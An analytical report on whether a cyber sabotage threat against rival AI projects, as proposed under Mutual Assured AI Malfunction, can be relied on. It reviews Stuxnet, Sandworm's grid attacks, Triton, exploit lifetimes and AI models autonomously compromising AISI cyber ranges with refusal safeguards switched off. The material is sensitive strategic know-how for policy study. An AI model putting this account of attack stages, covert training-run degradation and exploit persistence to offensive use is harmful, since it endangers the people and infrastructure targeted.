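# How Reliable Is a Threat to Sabotage a Rival AI Project by Cyberattack?

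## What is threatened, and what a cyber sabotage capability consists of

Cyber sabotage is the use of computer code to disrupt, damage or disable something an adversary depends on. States have used it against uranium centrifuges in Iran (the Stuxnet worm) and against the power grid in Ukraine. Since 2025 some strategists have argued that states will also use it, or threaten to use it, against rivals' AI projects, because a country that builds a sufficiently powerful AI system first could dominate the others or lose control of what it has built. The threat works only if the rival expects others to wreck a project that goes too far, and so stops before that point. Whether this can succeed depends partly on politics and partly on the technical question of whether a state can keep a working attack ready, for months or years, against a target whose owners keep changing it.

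Suppose a government warns a rival that it will disable the rival's leading AI project if the project hands its research over to AI systems. Eighteen months later, intelligence officers report that this has happened, and the head of government orders the attack. The unit that receives the order needs a way into the right network that is still open. Its code must still work on the machines there, some of which the rival has probably replaced since the warning. The defenders must fail to stop the attack. The damage must also last, because a project that recovers within a week has barely been delayed. A government that could have met all these conditions when it gave the warning may no longer be able to when it orders the attack.

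### The threat

The best-known version of the idea is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by the director of the Center for AI Safety, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". It argues that if a rival builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the rival may gain weapons that nobody else can counter, possibly including a way around nuclear deterrence. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. Other states therefore have reason to stop the project in either case, and a state that understands this should expect sabotage before its project nears completion. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the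 nuclear age.

They arrange the possible acts of sabotage as a ladder. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and the weights are the numbers that make up the finished model.

| Step | Acts that Hendrycks and colleagues give as examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' workplace messages, staff devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights; quietly degrading training runs; making chips fail more often |
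| Overt cyberattack | Attacking data centres or the power plants that supply them; deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres; threatening assets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and they advise states to avoid them by expanding their arsenal of cyberattacks. Their proposal therefore relies mostly on covert sabotage and overt cyberattack. They also regard preparing cyberattacks on data centres as fairly easy. In a table of AI problems they class it as "tame", meaning that it has clear boundaries and criteria for success. They class problems such as defining thresholds, signalling intent and watching the rival's projects as "wicked".

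The evidence they give does not fully support this claim. They write that a state could spy on most AI companies using a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. That may well be true, but being able to read engineers' messages is far from being able to stop a training run. Their better point is that training runs behave unpredictably even without bugs, so sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary problem. They also argue that nobody can protect a large AI project at bearable cost, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and push spending into the several hundreds of billions. But most of that argument concerns missiles, and a rival that wanted to keep out hackers would spend its money on other things.

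The suggested trigger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research and development that is fully autonomous rather than done by human researchers with AI assistance. They illustrate it with one AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, names the recursion as a redline but adds that deterrence can also work with thresholds that states leave partly vague.

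How long an attacker has after the crossing is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections have recursion leading to superintelligence in months to years, while one of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days to weeks. A state that found its capability broken could try to repair it if it had a year, but with only two weeks it would have to rely on what was already in place.

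MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, and Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that readers can't tell which is meant. The 2025 reply separates the two reasonably well. The descriptive claim is that states have strong motives to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, and that present-day AI development is vulnerable to such sabotage. MAIM's advice is that states should make the resulting danger more stable through agreed escalation ladders, talks about redlines, inspection, and restraint in fortifying their own projects. Other objections, such as the charge in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that the redlines are unclear and impossible to monitor, concern the politics of the threat more than the technical means of carrying it out.

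The capability to sabotage also matters to MAIM's descriptive claim, because a state that cannot sabotage reliably is not in the situation MAIM describes. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), list as open questions which methods states might use against each other's projects and how well those methods would work. They also point out that security at the leading AI projects has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects; nothing requires a project to keep its security within that range.

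### Denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. Punishment threatens to harm whoever commits a forbidden act, though the act may still succeed. Denial threatens to make the act fail. Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers has mostly relied on punishment, while MAIM relies mostly on denial. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM rests on preemption rather than retaliation, and they conclude that it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. Only the threats at the top of the ladder, against assets unrelated to AI, look like punishment.

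Denial requires more of a weapon than punishment does. A government that wants to punish a rival can choose among many things the rival values, and if one attack fails it can try another. But if it has promised to stop a particular project, it must be able to reach that project at roughly the moment the project crosses the line.

Smeets (2018), in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, finds a similar difference in effort between cyber capabilities aimed at a country's vital assets and those aimed at its military operations. A state can use one capability against vital assets wherever the adversary attacks. To target military operations, it needs a separate capability for each area in which the adversary might move, and it must keep working on all of them to keep them effective. An AI project could fall into either category, so the comparison is loose, but the same reasoning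 applies. The more closely a threat is tied to one target, the fewer alternatives a state has when its capability against that target lapses.

### The parts of the capability

Suppose a data centre trains AI models, and a program from an outside supplier runs the pumps that cool its chips. Because of a mistake in the program, it carries out commands in certain circumstances without checking who sent them. This mistake is a vulnerability. *Cyber Disarmament* (2026), a paper from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, uses the term for weaknesses in software, hardware and whole computer systems. Code that takes advantage of the mistake is an exploit. If the supplier doesn't know about the mistake, and so has issued no fix, the vulnerability is a zero-day.

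The attacker also needs access, a foothold inside the data centre's network from which it can reach the pump controller. The payload is the part that does the harm, in this case instructions that stop the pumps. If the supplier discovers the mistake, it will write a patch, which removes the vulnerability only at the sites that install it.

Any of these parts can fail while the others still work. The operators may install the patch, or they may switch to another make of pump because of price, without anyone having noticed the mistake. The security team may find the foothold and remove it. The engineers may add a second cooling circuit, so that the payload achieves nothing even though the exploit and the access still work.

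So an exploit alone is not a weapon. Hall (2017), in *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, illustrates this with Metasploit, a freely available toolkit of exploits. Following earlier work by Trey Herr, she counts something as a cyberweapon only if it combines an exploit with a means of delivery and a destructive payload. A government with many zero-days may therefore have no capability against a given AI laboratory.

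An attacker that loses a zero-day may still have other ways in. Hall notes that intruders often get in without one, through a deceptive email, a guessed password, a bribed or disgruntled insider, or a machine that nobody has updated. But these routes don't last indefinitely either, because passwords change and insiders resign.

The capability also includes people and equipment. *Cyber Disarmament* counts operational infrastructure and organisational practices as part of a cyber capability, along with technical tools. Smeets lists the stages of an operation as reconnaissance, intrusion, privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions inside the network) and delivery of the payload. A state that wants to strike soon after a threshold is crossed has to complete most of these stages beforehand, and someone has to keep checking that the results still hold.

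Attackers need both general skill and knowledge of the particular target. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets agreed that attackers on a power grid have to understand that grid and its specific devices, as well as how grids work in general.

### Why code is unlike a missile in a silo

Whether a missile in a silo will work depends mainly on its own condition. Its owner can inspect it, replace ageing parts and test-fire another missile of the same type. If the target is a city or a dam, it will not move. Missiles do decay, and targets can acquire defences, but the owner can usually foresee both.

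Sabotage code depends on the present state of somebody else's computers, so a change its owner knows nothing about can make it useless. The harm it can do is also hard to measure. A warhead's yield is given in megatons, but Smeets notes that no equivalent convention exists for code, because the harm depends on the target. Testing the code against real systems may alert the adversary to the flaw, which it can then fix. Hall observes that a wealthy state can practise on a faithful replica instead. However, the replica will resemble the target as it was when spies last observed it, and the target may have changed since.

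The political scientist Max Smeets, in *A Matter of Time*, has given the fullest theory of this. He calls cyberweapons transitory, meaning that they can cause harm only for a limited time, and argues that they differ from other weapons in this respect both in degree and in kind. His account starts from a life cycle, which Hall sets out as six events:

1. A programmer introduces the flaw.
2. Someone discovers it.
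3. An attacker exploits it.
4. The maker of the product becomes aware of it.
5. The public learns of it.
6. The maker releases a patch.

The order of these events can vary. A zero-day attack comes before the maker knows about the vulnerability, while many other attacks come after the public announcement, against users who have been slow to react. In principle the weapon can work at any time between the first event and the last. Hall adds that the release of a patch does not close this window, because users still have to install it, and some never do. This helps a criminal who wants thousands of victims and doesn't mind which, but it is much less useful to a state that has to disable one well-staffed laboratory, because all that matters then is when that laboratory installs the fix.

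Many writers call cyberweapons "single-use" or "perishable" because an attack reveals the flaw it exploits. Transitoriness also covers weapons that expire before they are used, which matters for a threat held in reserve, because a deterrent that works is never used. Hall lists several ways this can happen: an insider exposes the flaw, a hired tester finds it, a third party passes it on, or a routine upgrade removes it by accident. After an accidental fix, even the defender doesn't know the flaw is gone, and the attacker may not know either unless it checks.

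Smeets develops six propositions to explain why some capabilities last longer than others. They are based on technical features (the type of vulnerability, access and payload) and on the characteristics of the attacker and the defender.

The clearest case is the payload, which affects how soon a capability is discovered once it is used, but not how long it stays usable before then. In Hall's summary of the theory, code that takes down a whole system is discovered sooner, while code that only spies can go unnoticed for much longer. Hitting more targets also leads to earlier discovery. On the MAIM ladder, this favours covert degradation over an open shutdown, at least if the attacker hopes to use the same means again.

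The other factors also affect that waiting period. A flaw built into hardware is generally harder to remove than one in a program that updates every week. A foothold in a network with an internet connection is easier to revisit than one in an isolated network, though probably also easier to discover by chance. A rich attacker can watch for changes and prepare replacements, so Smeets concludes that transitoriness benefits great powers. An alert defender shortens the period in all these cases. An AI project that fears sabotage by a major power has reason to be alert, so its resources work against the attacker's.

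Smeets suggests that this dependence on time may also explain why states have used cyberweapons so much less than cyber espionage. There are other possible causes, and he names one in his interview with Hear This Idea. Some military cyber commands, including those of Germany and the Netherlands, need a parliamentary mandate before they may operate, which leaves them short of practice and makes it harder to keep good people.

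A cyber weapon that soon stops working can also still be useful if its owner can quickly make another. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists transitory capabilities and attackers' ability to regenerate them rapidly among the features of cyber conflict. If both features hold for attacks on a guarded AI project, a state could tolerate constantly losing capabilities. If it can't replace them quickly, it will at times be unable to carry out its threat.

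### Four quantities to follow

How far a government can rely on its threat depends on four quantities. Two of these are how long it takes to build a capability against the particular project, from the decision to readiness, and how long the finished capability stays usable if held in reserve. They have to be considered together, because a state that builds one capability at a time will be unready most of the time if building takes a year and the result lasts three months, but seldom if those figures are reversed.

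The next quantity is the chance that an attack that looks ready when the order comes gets past the defences and works as intended. The last is the length of the delay it causes, which can be small even when everything else goes well. In December 2015, after many months of preparation, hackers took down almost 60 electrical substations in Ukraine. Smeets recounts that more than 230,000 people lost power for several hours. An AI project that suffered the same interruption would lose those hours, plus any training progress since the last checkpoint, the saved copy from which the run can restart.

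## How long a sabotage capability takes to build

Governments almost never reveal when they decided to build a cyber weapon, so outsiders can't measure lead time from the start. Investigators instead date traces such as the registration of a server, the time stamp a compiler leaves in a program, or the first sign of an intruder in a log. Published lead times are therefore minimums, and they range from nearly four years for Stuxnet to about two months for an attempted attack on Ukraine's grid in 2022. The reason the 2022 figure is so much smaller matters a great deal for a threat against an AI project.

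### The stages and what sets their pace

An attacker needs time for reconnaissance, intrusion and delivery, and also to learn how the target's equipment and operators behave, build a payload for that equipment and test the payload on a replica. These stages overlap. For instance, an attacker whose test fails usually has to go back for more information.

More staff and money can speed up the writing of code and the search for a way in, since several teams can try different routes at once. They help less when the work has to wait for other people or equipment. An insider can report on a plant only when his employer next sends him there. Code meant for a network without an internet connection has to wait until someone carries it in. A replica of a rare machine takes time to find or build, and then it has to run long enough to break. Haste also adds risk at every stage. For example, an intruder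 who searches a network quickly is likely to set off more alarms than one who spends months on it.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It targeted Iran's plant at Natanz, which enriched uranium in fast-spinning tubes called centrifuges, linked in groups of 164 called cascades.

*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, analyses the earliest recovered version of the Stuxnet worm. That version's control servers date from November 2005, and somebody submitted a copy to a public malware scanner in November 2007. The next known version has a compilation date of 22 June 2009, and two more followed in March and April 2010. Symantec dates the worm's discovery to July 2010.

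The 2007 version of Stuxnet already contained detailed knowledge of the plant. It checked for equipment labels that matched the numbering of the halls at Natanz, and it included a table of the number of centrifuges expected in each of a cascade's 15 stages. The payload closed valves in up to six cascades while replaying normal readings to the operators. Yet this version exploited no flaw in Microsoft Windows and spread only through project files for the Siemens software that engineers used to program the plant's controllers. The four Windows zero-days that made Stuxnet famous came later, one in the June 2009 version and the other three in 2010. The attackers therefore understood the plant more than two years before they deployed most of those exploits, which mainly helped the worm spread.

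Much of that understanding came from outside the computers. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that the operation began with a program that mapped the plant's control systems and took months to send back its data. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence supplied information about Natanz and later helped get the code inside. For the test stage, according to Sanger, the United States used centrifuges that Libya had surrendered in 2003, and officials eventually laid the wreckage of one on a table in the White House. The centrifuges were of the same basic Pakistani design as Iran's, and few attackers could have obtained such machines at any price.

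Even after delivery, the 2007 code delayed its attack. McDonald and colleagues found that it checked whether cascades had been running long enough and waited for the enrichment process to reach a steady state. Reaching that state could take about 30 days, and more programmers would not have shortened the wait.

It is unclear whether that first payload worked. Later versions changed the speed of the centrifuges instead of closing valves, and McDonald and colleagues infer from this that the valve attack did not fully meet its goals. If they are right, the attackers needed a second payload, and a working capability took about three years and seven months to build, counting from the registration of the servers to the June 2009 version.

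Accounts of the damage differ mainly because they divide the same number by different totals. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a report from the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, infers from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Sanger's account gives nearly 1,000 out of 5,000, or a fifth. That total is close to the 4,920 machines that inspectors found enriching uranium at the end of May 2009. The 11% figure comes from dividing by all the centrifuges installed, about 8,700 in November 2009, many of which weren't enriching uranium. Both percentages depend on the inference that Stuxnet was the cause, because inspectors saw only that machines had gone, and centrifuges of this model often broke without sabotage.

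### fast16

Stuxnet may have had a predecessor that attacked calculations instead of machinery. *fast16* (2026), a study by the security company SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, describes malware whose main components carry compilation dates from June to August 2005. One component ran deep in the operating system and altered certain engineering programs in memory as the computer loaded them, so that they gave slightly wrong results. The malware could also spread through the local network, so that an engineer who repeated a calculation on a second computer would get the same wrong result.

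The attackers targeted a narrow set of programs. fast16 contained 101 rules for finding and changing code, and when SentinelLABS ran them against a large collection of software from the period, fewer than ten files matched two or more. The strongest matches were three simulation packages, used for crash testing, structural analysis and modelling water flows. One of them, LS-DYNA, also appears in public reporting on Iranian research relevant to nuclear weapons. A security researcher blogging at Reversemode (2026) considers it plausible that Iran relied on such software at the time. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, writes that the malware was probably American and that its operators deployed it against Iran. By May 2026, SentinelLABS had not identified all the altered programs and could not say what harm the attackers intended or whether they achieved it.

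Fast16 is the closest known precedent for the covert step on the MAIM ladder, quietly degrading a training run. SentinelLABS similarly calls it a harbinger of sabotage against very expensive computing workloads. But it is a poor guide to lead time. A compilation date shows when the builders finished a component, not when they started. The likely targets were also commercial products, which the attackers could buy and take apart. AI developers write much of their training software themselves and change it often, so an attacker would first have to steal it and then keep up with the changes.

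fast16's design shows an early interest in reuse. Its builders put the parts that installed and spread the malware into a general carrier and kept the task-specific payloads separate. SentinelLABS concludes that the builders could adapt the malware to a new target while leaving the carrier mostly unchanged.

### Ukraine's grid and a Saudi safety system

Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, has attacked Ukraine's electricity supply repeatedly, so its lead times can be compared over several years. The *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme for the security of industrial systems, describes how Sandworm caused the blackout of December 2015 by opening breakers at three regional distributors. The earliest phishing emails that analysts have linked to the attack date from May 2014, nineteen months before. The intruders spent at least six months inside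 the distributors' networks, collecting passwords and learning how the operators worked. They then opened many of the breakers through the operators' own control screens.

Just under a year later, on 17 December 2016, Sandworm cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time a program called Industroyer sent the commands automatically, in the communication protocols that substation equipment uses. Outsiders don't know when work on Industroyer started, so the interval between the two attacks doesn't show how long it took to build. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers also tried to disable the protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. According to Slowik, they hoped that restoring the power would then physically damage the equipment, but this part of the plan failed because of a programming error. A thorough test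 on a replica might have caught the error.

Triton, the malware that struck a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, took longer. It targeted the safety system, a separate set of controllers that shuts the plant down when pressures or temperatures become dangerous. Martin Giles reported in MIT Technology Review in 2019 that the intruders had been in the company's office network since 2014. They had to work out the safety controllers' undocumented protocol, and they found a zero-day in the controllers' built-in software. In June and again in August 2017, the controllers detected a problem and shut down part of the plant, as designed. The second shutdown led investigators to the malware. After about three years, the attackers had reached one of the best-protected parts of the plant, but their code still didn't work as they needed on the real equipment.

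Sandworm moved much faster in 2022. In April, the security company ESET and Ukrainian officials found a new version of Industroyer in an energy company's network. The officials said the attackers had broken in by February at the latest. The program's compilation date was 23 March, sixteen days before the attackers had scheduled it to run. ESET concluded that its makers had worked from the 2016 source code. The new version could use only one of the original's four protocols. Ukraine reported that defenders had stopped the attack.

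Investigators have dated the stages of the October 2022 attack most closely. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, reconstructed it for Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that had responded to the incident. Sandworm was in the victim's network by June, though Mandiant could not establish how it got in. The group may have reached the system that supervised the substations in July. One attack file is dated 23 September, which suggests that Sandworm went from first access to the control system to a finished payload in about two months. On 10 October it ran the payload, probably to open circuit breakers, and the power failed while Russian missiles were striking infrastructure in several cities.

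| Case | Known lead time | Reuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 (2005) | Unknown | General carrier with exchangeable payloads | Unknown |
| Stuxnet (2005–2010) | About 3 years 7 months to the version of June 2009 | Later versions rebuilt parts of the first | Probably about 1,000 centrifuges lost |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | 6 to 19 months | Existing intrusion malware | Blackout of several hours |
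| Ukraine, December 2016 | Unknown | New code for substations; experience from 2015 | Blackout of about an hour; attempt at physical damage failed |
| Triton (2017) | About 3 years | Code written for one make of safety controller | Two plant shutdowns, then discovery |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | About 2 months | Source code of 2016 | Stopped, according to Ukraine |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | 3 to 4 months, including about 2 for the payload | General intrusion tools; the victim's own control software | Blackout during missile strikes |

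### Why the lead times fell

Part of the fall in development time comes from measuring from different starting points. Stuxnet's development is counted from when its makers registered servers, perhaps before they had accessed any computer in Iran. The 2022 attacks are counted from when the intruders appear in the victim's logs, and by then Sandworm had been studying Ukrainian electricity companies for about eight years. Sandworm did not have to repeat that work for the later attacks, but a state that turned to an unfamiliar target would have to do something like it first.

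Reuse of code clearly explains how quickly Sandworm prepared the April 2022 attack, but not the October one, which used no part of Industroyer. According to Proska and colleagues, Sandworm sent its commands in October through a tool in the victim's own control software, MicroSCADA. They think that using such ready-made tools probably saved Sandworm time and resources, and that Russia could develop similar attacks against other manufacturers' control systems. This is evidence that sabotage attacks in general have become faster to develop, because the technique isn't tied to one product.

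However, the victim made it easy by running an unsupported version of MicroSCADA that left the relevant interface open by default. The manufacturer had closed that interface in new versions since 2014. The forecast about other control systems may well be right for neglected ones, but it provides little information about a well-maintained network whose owners expect an attack.

Sandworm had also become less ambitious. Proska and colleagues point out that in the blackouts of 2015 and 2016 the attackers also disrupted the control network in several other ways, such as disabling backup power supplies, damaging communication equipment and wiping computers. In October 2022 they only issued commands there. Two days later they deployed a wiper, a program that destroys data, but only in the office network. Proska and colleagues think this may reflect a lack of coordination, since wiping the control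 system would have helped to hide the attackers' tracks.

In late December 2025, someone attacked two Polish power plants and other energy systems with a new wiper, and ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm, according to ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026). The country's electricity supply held. We can infer little from this attack about how fast Sandworm can learn a new industrial process outside Ukraine, because erasing data requires less knowledge of a power plant than operating its breakers does.

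On balance, the public record suggests that attackers have generally become faster at gaining entry and building simple payloads. It doesn't show that anyone has learned an unfamiliar, well-maintained system and built a damaging payload for it within a few months. Judging by the first Ukrainian attack and Triton, a state that had never penetrated a particular AI company should probably plan on one to three years if it had no help from AI. A second attack on the same company, or on another that used the same equipment and software, could take much less time.

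### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations work by subversion, in which the attacker secretly turns somebody else's system against its owner. The attacker depends on a system it didn't design and on staying hidden until it has what it needs. This creates a tradeoff between speed (how soon the operation produces its effect), intensity (how much harm it does) and control (how far the attacker can determine what happens, and to whom). Improving one tends to reduce the others, so an attacker can't simply decide to be quick.

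Precise control takes time because it requires study and testing. An attacker that hurries learns less about the system, so it may overlook a safeguard or cause something it didn't intend. Causing greater harm usually requires reaching more machines or better-protected ones, which takes longer and gives defenders more chances to notice.

Maschmeyer tested the argument on Russian operations against Ukraine, including the first two blackouts and NotPetya. NotPetya was a wiper that Sandworm released in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread by itself, did more damage than any cyberattack before it, and escaped the attackers' control. It crippled companies around the world, some of them Russian, and the White House later put the cost at about $10 billion. The 2016 blackout shows a different trade-off. Sandworm had apparently aimed for lasting damage, a far more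 intense effect than that of the 2015 blackout, but it didn't control the equipment well enough to achieve it.

Most of the cases that Maschmeyer didn't cover fit his argument. Stuxnet did considerable damage with fairly precise targeting, and it took years. The October 2022 attack was fast and, as far as anyone knows, stayed on its target, but its direct effect was modest. Triton fits less well, because its makers took their time and still lacked control. Taking longer evidently makes control possible but doesn't guarantee it.

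The trilemma describes what an attacker gives up at a given level of skill and resources. With more of both, an attacker can improve on all three at once, as Sandworm arguably did in some respects between 2015 and 2022. Maschmeyer's evidence also comes from only one attacker and one victim. A richer state with better engineers might face the same trade-offs at a higher level of performance.

Still, carrying out the threat in MAIM requires an attack that comes soon after the rival crosses the threshold and sets the project back substantially. The attack should also spare hospitals, other companies and the attacker's own allies, because otherwise an attack meant only to stop the project could start a wider conflict.

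### Whether AI removes the delay

Advances in AI since spring 2026 cast doubt on any estimate of lead time based on human hackers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measures their hacking skill on simulated networks called cyber ranges. A model has to get through the whole network on its own, combining many steps and recovering from mistakes.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three tries out of ten. In May a newer version solved The Last Ones six times out of ten and AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, three times out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI had cautioned in April that its ranges were easier than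 real networks because they had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have triggered an alarm.

The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted route for the models to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news site's account of the test, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs at a median cost of about $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, at $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own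 tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

Headlines such as Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) report the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even if the typical run took several times as long, it would finish within days. In 2022, Sandworm needed about a month to get from the victim's office network to its control system.

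The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, but this matters little here because a state could do the same with its own models or a stolen copy of someone else's. The lack of a security team matters far more. Zero Energy had automated defences but nobody who watched for intruders and threw them out, so the test does not show whether a model could stay hidden or keep its access. A setup error also let the models reach more internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they began with a foothold, so the result is better evidence about movement inside a network than about entry from outside. The simulated network was also smaller than most corporate ones and lacked cloud services and real users, which would have added both obstacles and ways in.

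AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do, probably rightly, since they solved the range the first time anyone used it. Tests on real products show a similar advance. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, though none in the hardest tier. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports that AI is also speeding up the search for flaws in the small computers inside industrial and household devices. Real attacks have lagged behind. In November, British officials expected AI to make attackers faster and more efficient, but *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation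 rise to match the number of newly discovered flaws.

If AI had carried out Sandworm's October 2022 intrusion in a day or two, the whole operation would have been about a third shorter. Moving from the office network to the control system took a month, and nearly all of that time would have been saved. Learning the control system and preparing the payload took another two months, which faster intrusion would not have shortened.

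AI could have shortened those two months as well. Sandworm had to understand a commercial product whose manufacturer publishes documentation, and write commands in its language. Current models are good at both tasks. The Cooling Tower results suggest that they can also apply such knowledge to an industrial process, though the process was simulated and, in May, they succeeded in fewer than half the attempts. An AI agent can read manuals, engineers' emails and network diagrams much faster than people can, so it might have prepared a similar payload in days.

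Even with AI, stages that depend on the behaviour of physical equipment, or on facts not stored on any computer in the network, would stay slow. AI could have written much of Stuxnet quickly, but it could not have produced Libya's centrifuges or sped up the insider's visits to Natanz. The attackers would still have had to spin real centrifuges until they broke, because nobody had measured how Iran's would respond to the attack.

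An AI project falls somewhere between a centrifuge plant and an ordinary office network in how long an attacker needs to prepare. Most of what the attacker needs to know about a training run is in digital form: the code, job schedule, checkpoint locations and recovery instructions. A state with a large AI industry also has engineers who run similar systems, and it can test a payload on its own chips. This stage would probably go much faster than it did at Natanz. It would take longer to learn about the cooling and power equipment and the staff's unwritten habits, such as whom they call when a run fails and how quickly they can rebuild a cluster. An attacker also can't learn from a small replica how a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips behaves when part of it breaks.

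With AI, a capable state might therefore need weeks rather than a year or more to build the means to delete files or stop jobs, provided that it already has a foothold in the network and the defenders don't notice its agents. It is still safer to assume a lead time of many months for damaging equipment, or for introducing errors into a training run that are subtle enough to escape the developers. The defenders have AI too, and a project near the threshold would have some of the best models in the world to watch its network.

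## How long an unused exploit keeps working

Preparing an attack on an unfamiliar AI project can take a year or more, and the attackers need some of their exploits early, to get in and look around. Those exploits can stop working before the rest of the capability is ready, or afterward, before anyone orders the attack. In the best public data, which predate the large-scale use of AI to find flaws, a zero-day exploit lasted nearly seven years on average before an outsider published the flaw. That average is too optimistic for a threat held in reserve, because about a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and an attack may need several to work at once. It also doesn't account for exploits that failed because somebody rewrote or replaced the software.

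### Ways to lose an exploit

Often someone else finds the flaw that an exploit uses and reports it to the software's maker. Software companies employ people to look for flaws, and many also pay outsiders a bounty for each one they report. The exploit keeps working until the maker has written a fix, which can take months. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (Hall and Rowe, 2018) describes a flaw that a researcher reported to Microsoft in October 2016. Attackers began using it in January 2017, and Microsoft didn't release a patch until April.

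A maker can also remove a flaw without noticing it. Programmers rewrite old code to make it faster or to add features, and the mistake disappears with the lines that contained it. A new general defence can also stop an exploit from working by blocking the technique it depends on, even though the flaw remains. Occasionally a change helps the attacker. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, mention a flaw that nobody could exploit in the 32-bit version of a system. It became exploitable in the 64-bit version and went unpatched for more than five years.

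An unused exploit can stop working if the target switches to another supplier, turns off a feature or retires old machines. The attacker may not learn of this, because the exploit still works as a zero-day elsewhere.

Exploits also leak. One research team told Ablon and Bogart about brokers who had resold its exploits to several parties. Theft can be worse, because a thief who copies one exploit will probably copy others stored with it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of exploits widely believed to have come from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched a month earlier.

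### RAND's measurement

Ablon and Bogart studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that belonged to a group they call BUSBY to hide its identity. BUSBY, which finds zero-days and builds exploits, gave them access that outsiders almost never get. Governments use many of BUSBY's products and some of its researchers had worked for governments, so the collection is probably similar to part of a state's own stock. Three analysts dated each exploit from the day BUSBY found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, then spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching databases, mailing lists and blogs for signs that an outsider had published it.

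By March 2016, outsiders had published 75 of the 207 flaws, usually with a patch, and BUSBY had disclosed eight itself. Makers had unknowingly removed another 21 by revising their code, although those exploits still worked on older versions. Another 66 were still secret and present in current products, and 13 were in products that nobody maintained, so they would never be patched. The status of the remaining 24 was uncertain.

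Ablon and Bogart estimated lifetimes from 127 exploits with known discovery dates, all either still secret or published by outsiders. Averaging only the completed lifetimes would have given far too low a figure, because the longest-lasting exploits were still secret when the study ended. They therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The average lifetime was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.39 to 8.84, and the median was 5.07 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted at least 9.53. The average is less certain than the median because it depends on a guess about how much longer the oldest exploits would have lasted, and only seven were still under observation after eight years.

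The quarter of exploits that fail early matter most for planning, because a state that finds an exploit at the start of an 18-month preparation has about a one-in-four chance of losing it before the attack is ready. Buyers don't seem to expect exploits to last long. One team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy if an exploit lasted a year. Ablon and Bogart advise planners to rely on a specific zero-day mainly for short-term operations.

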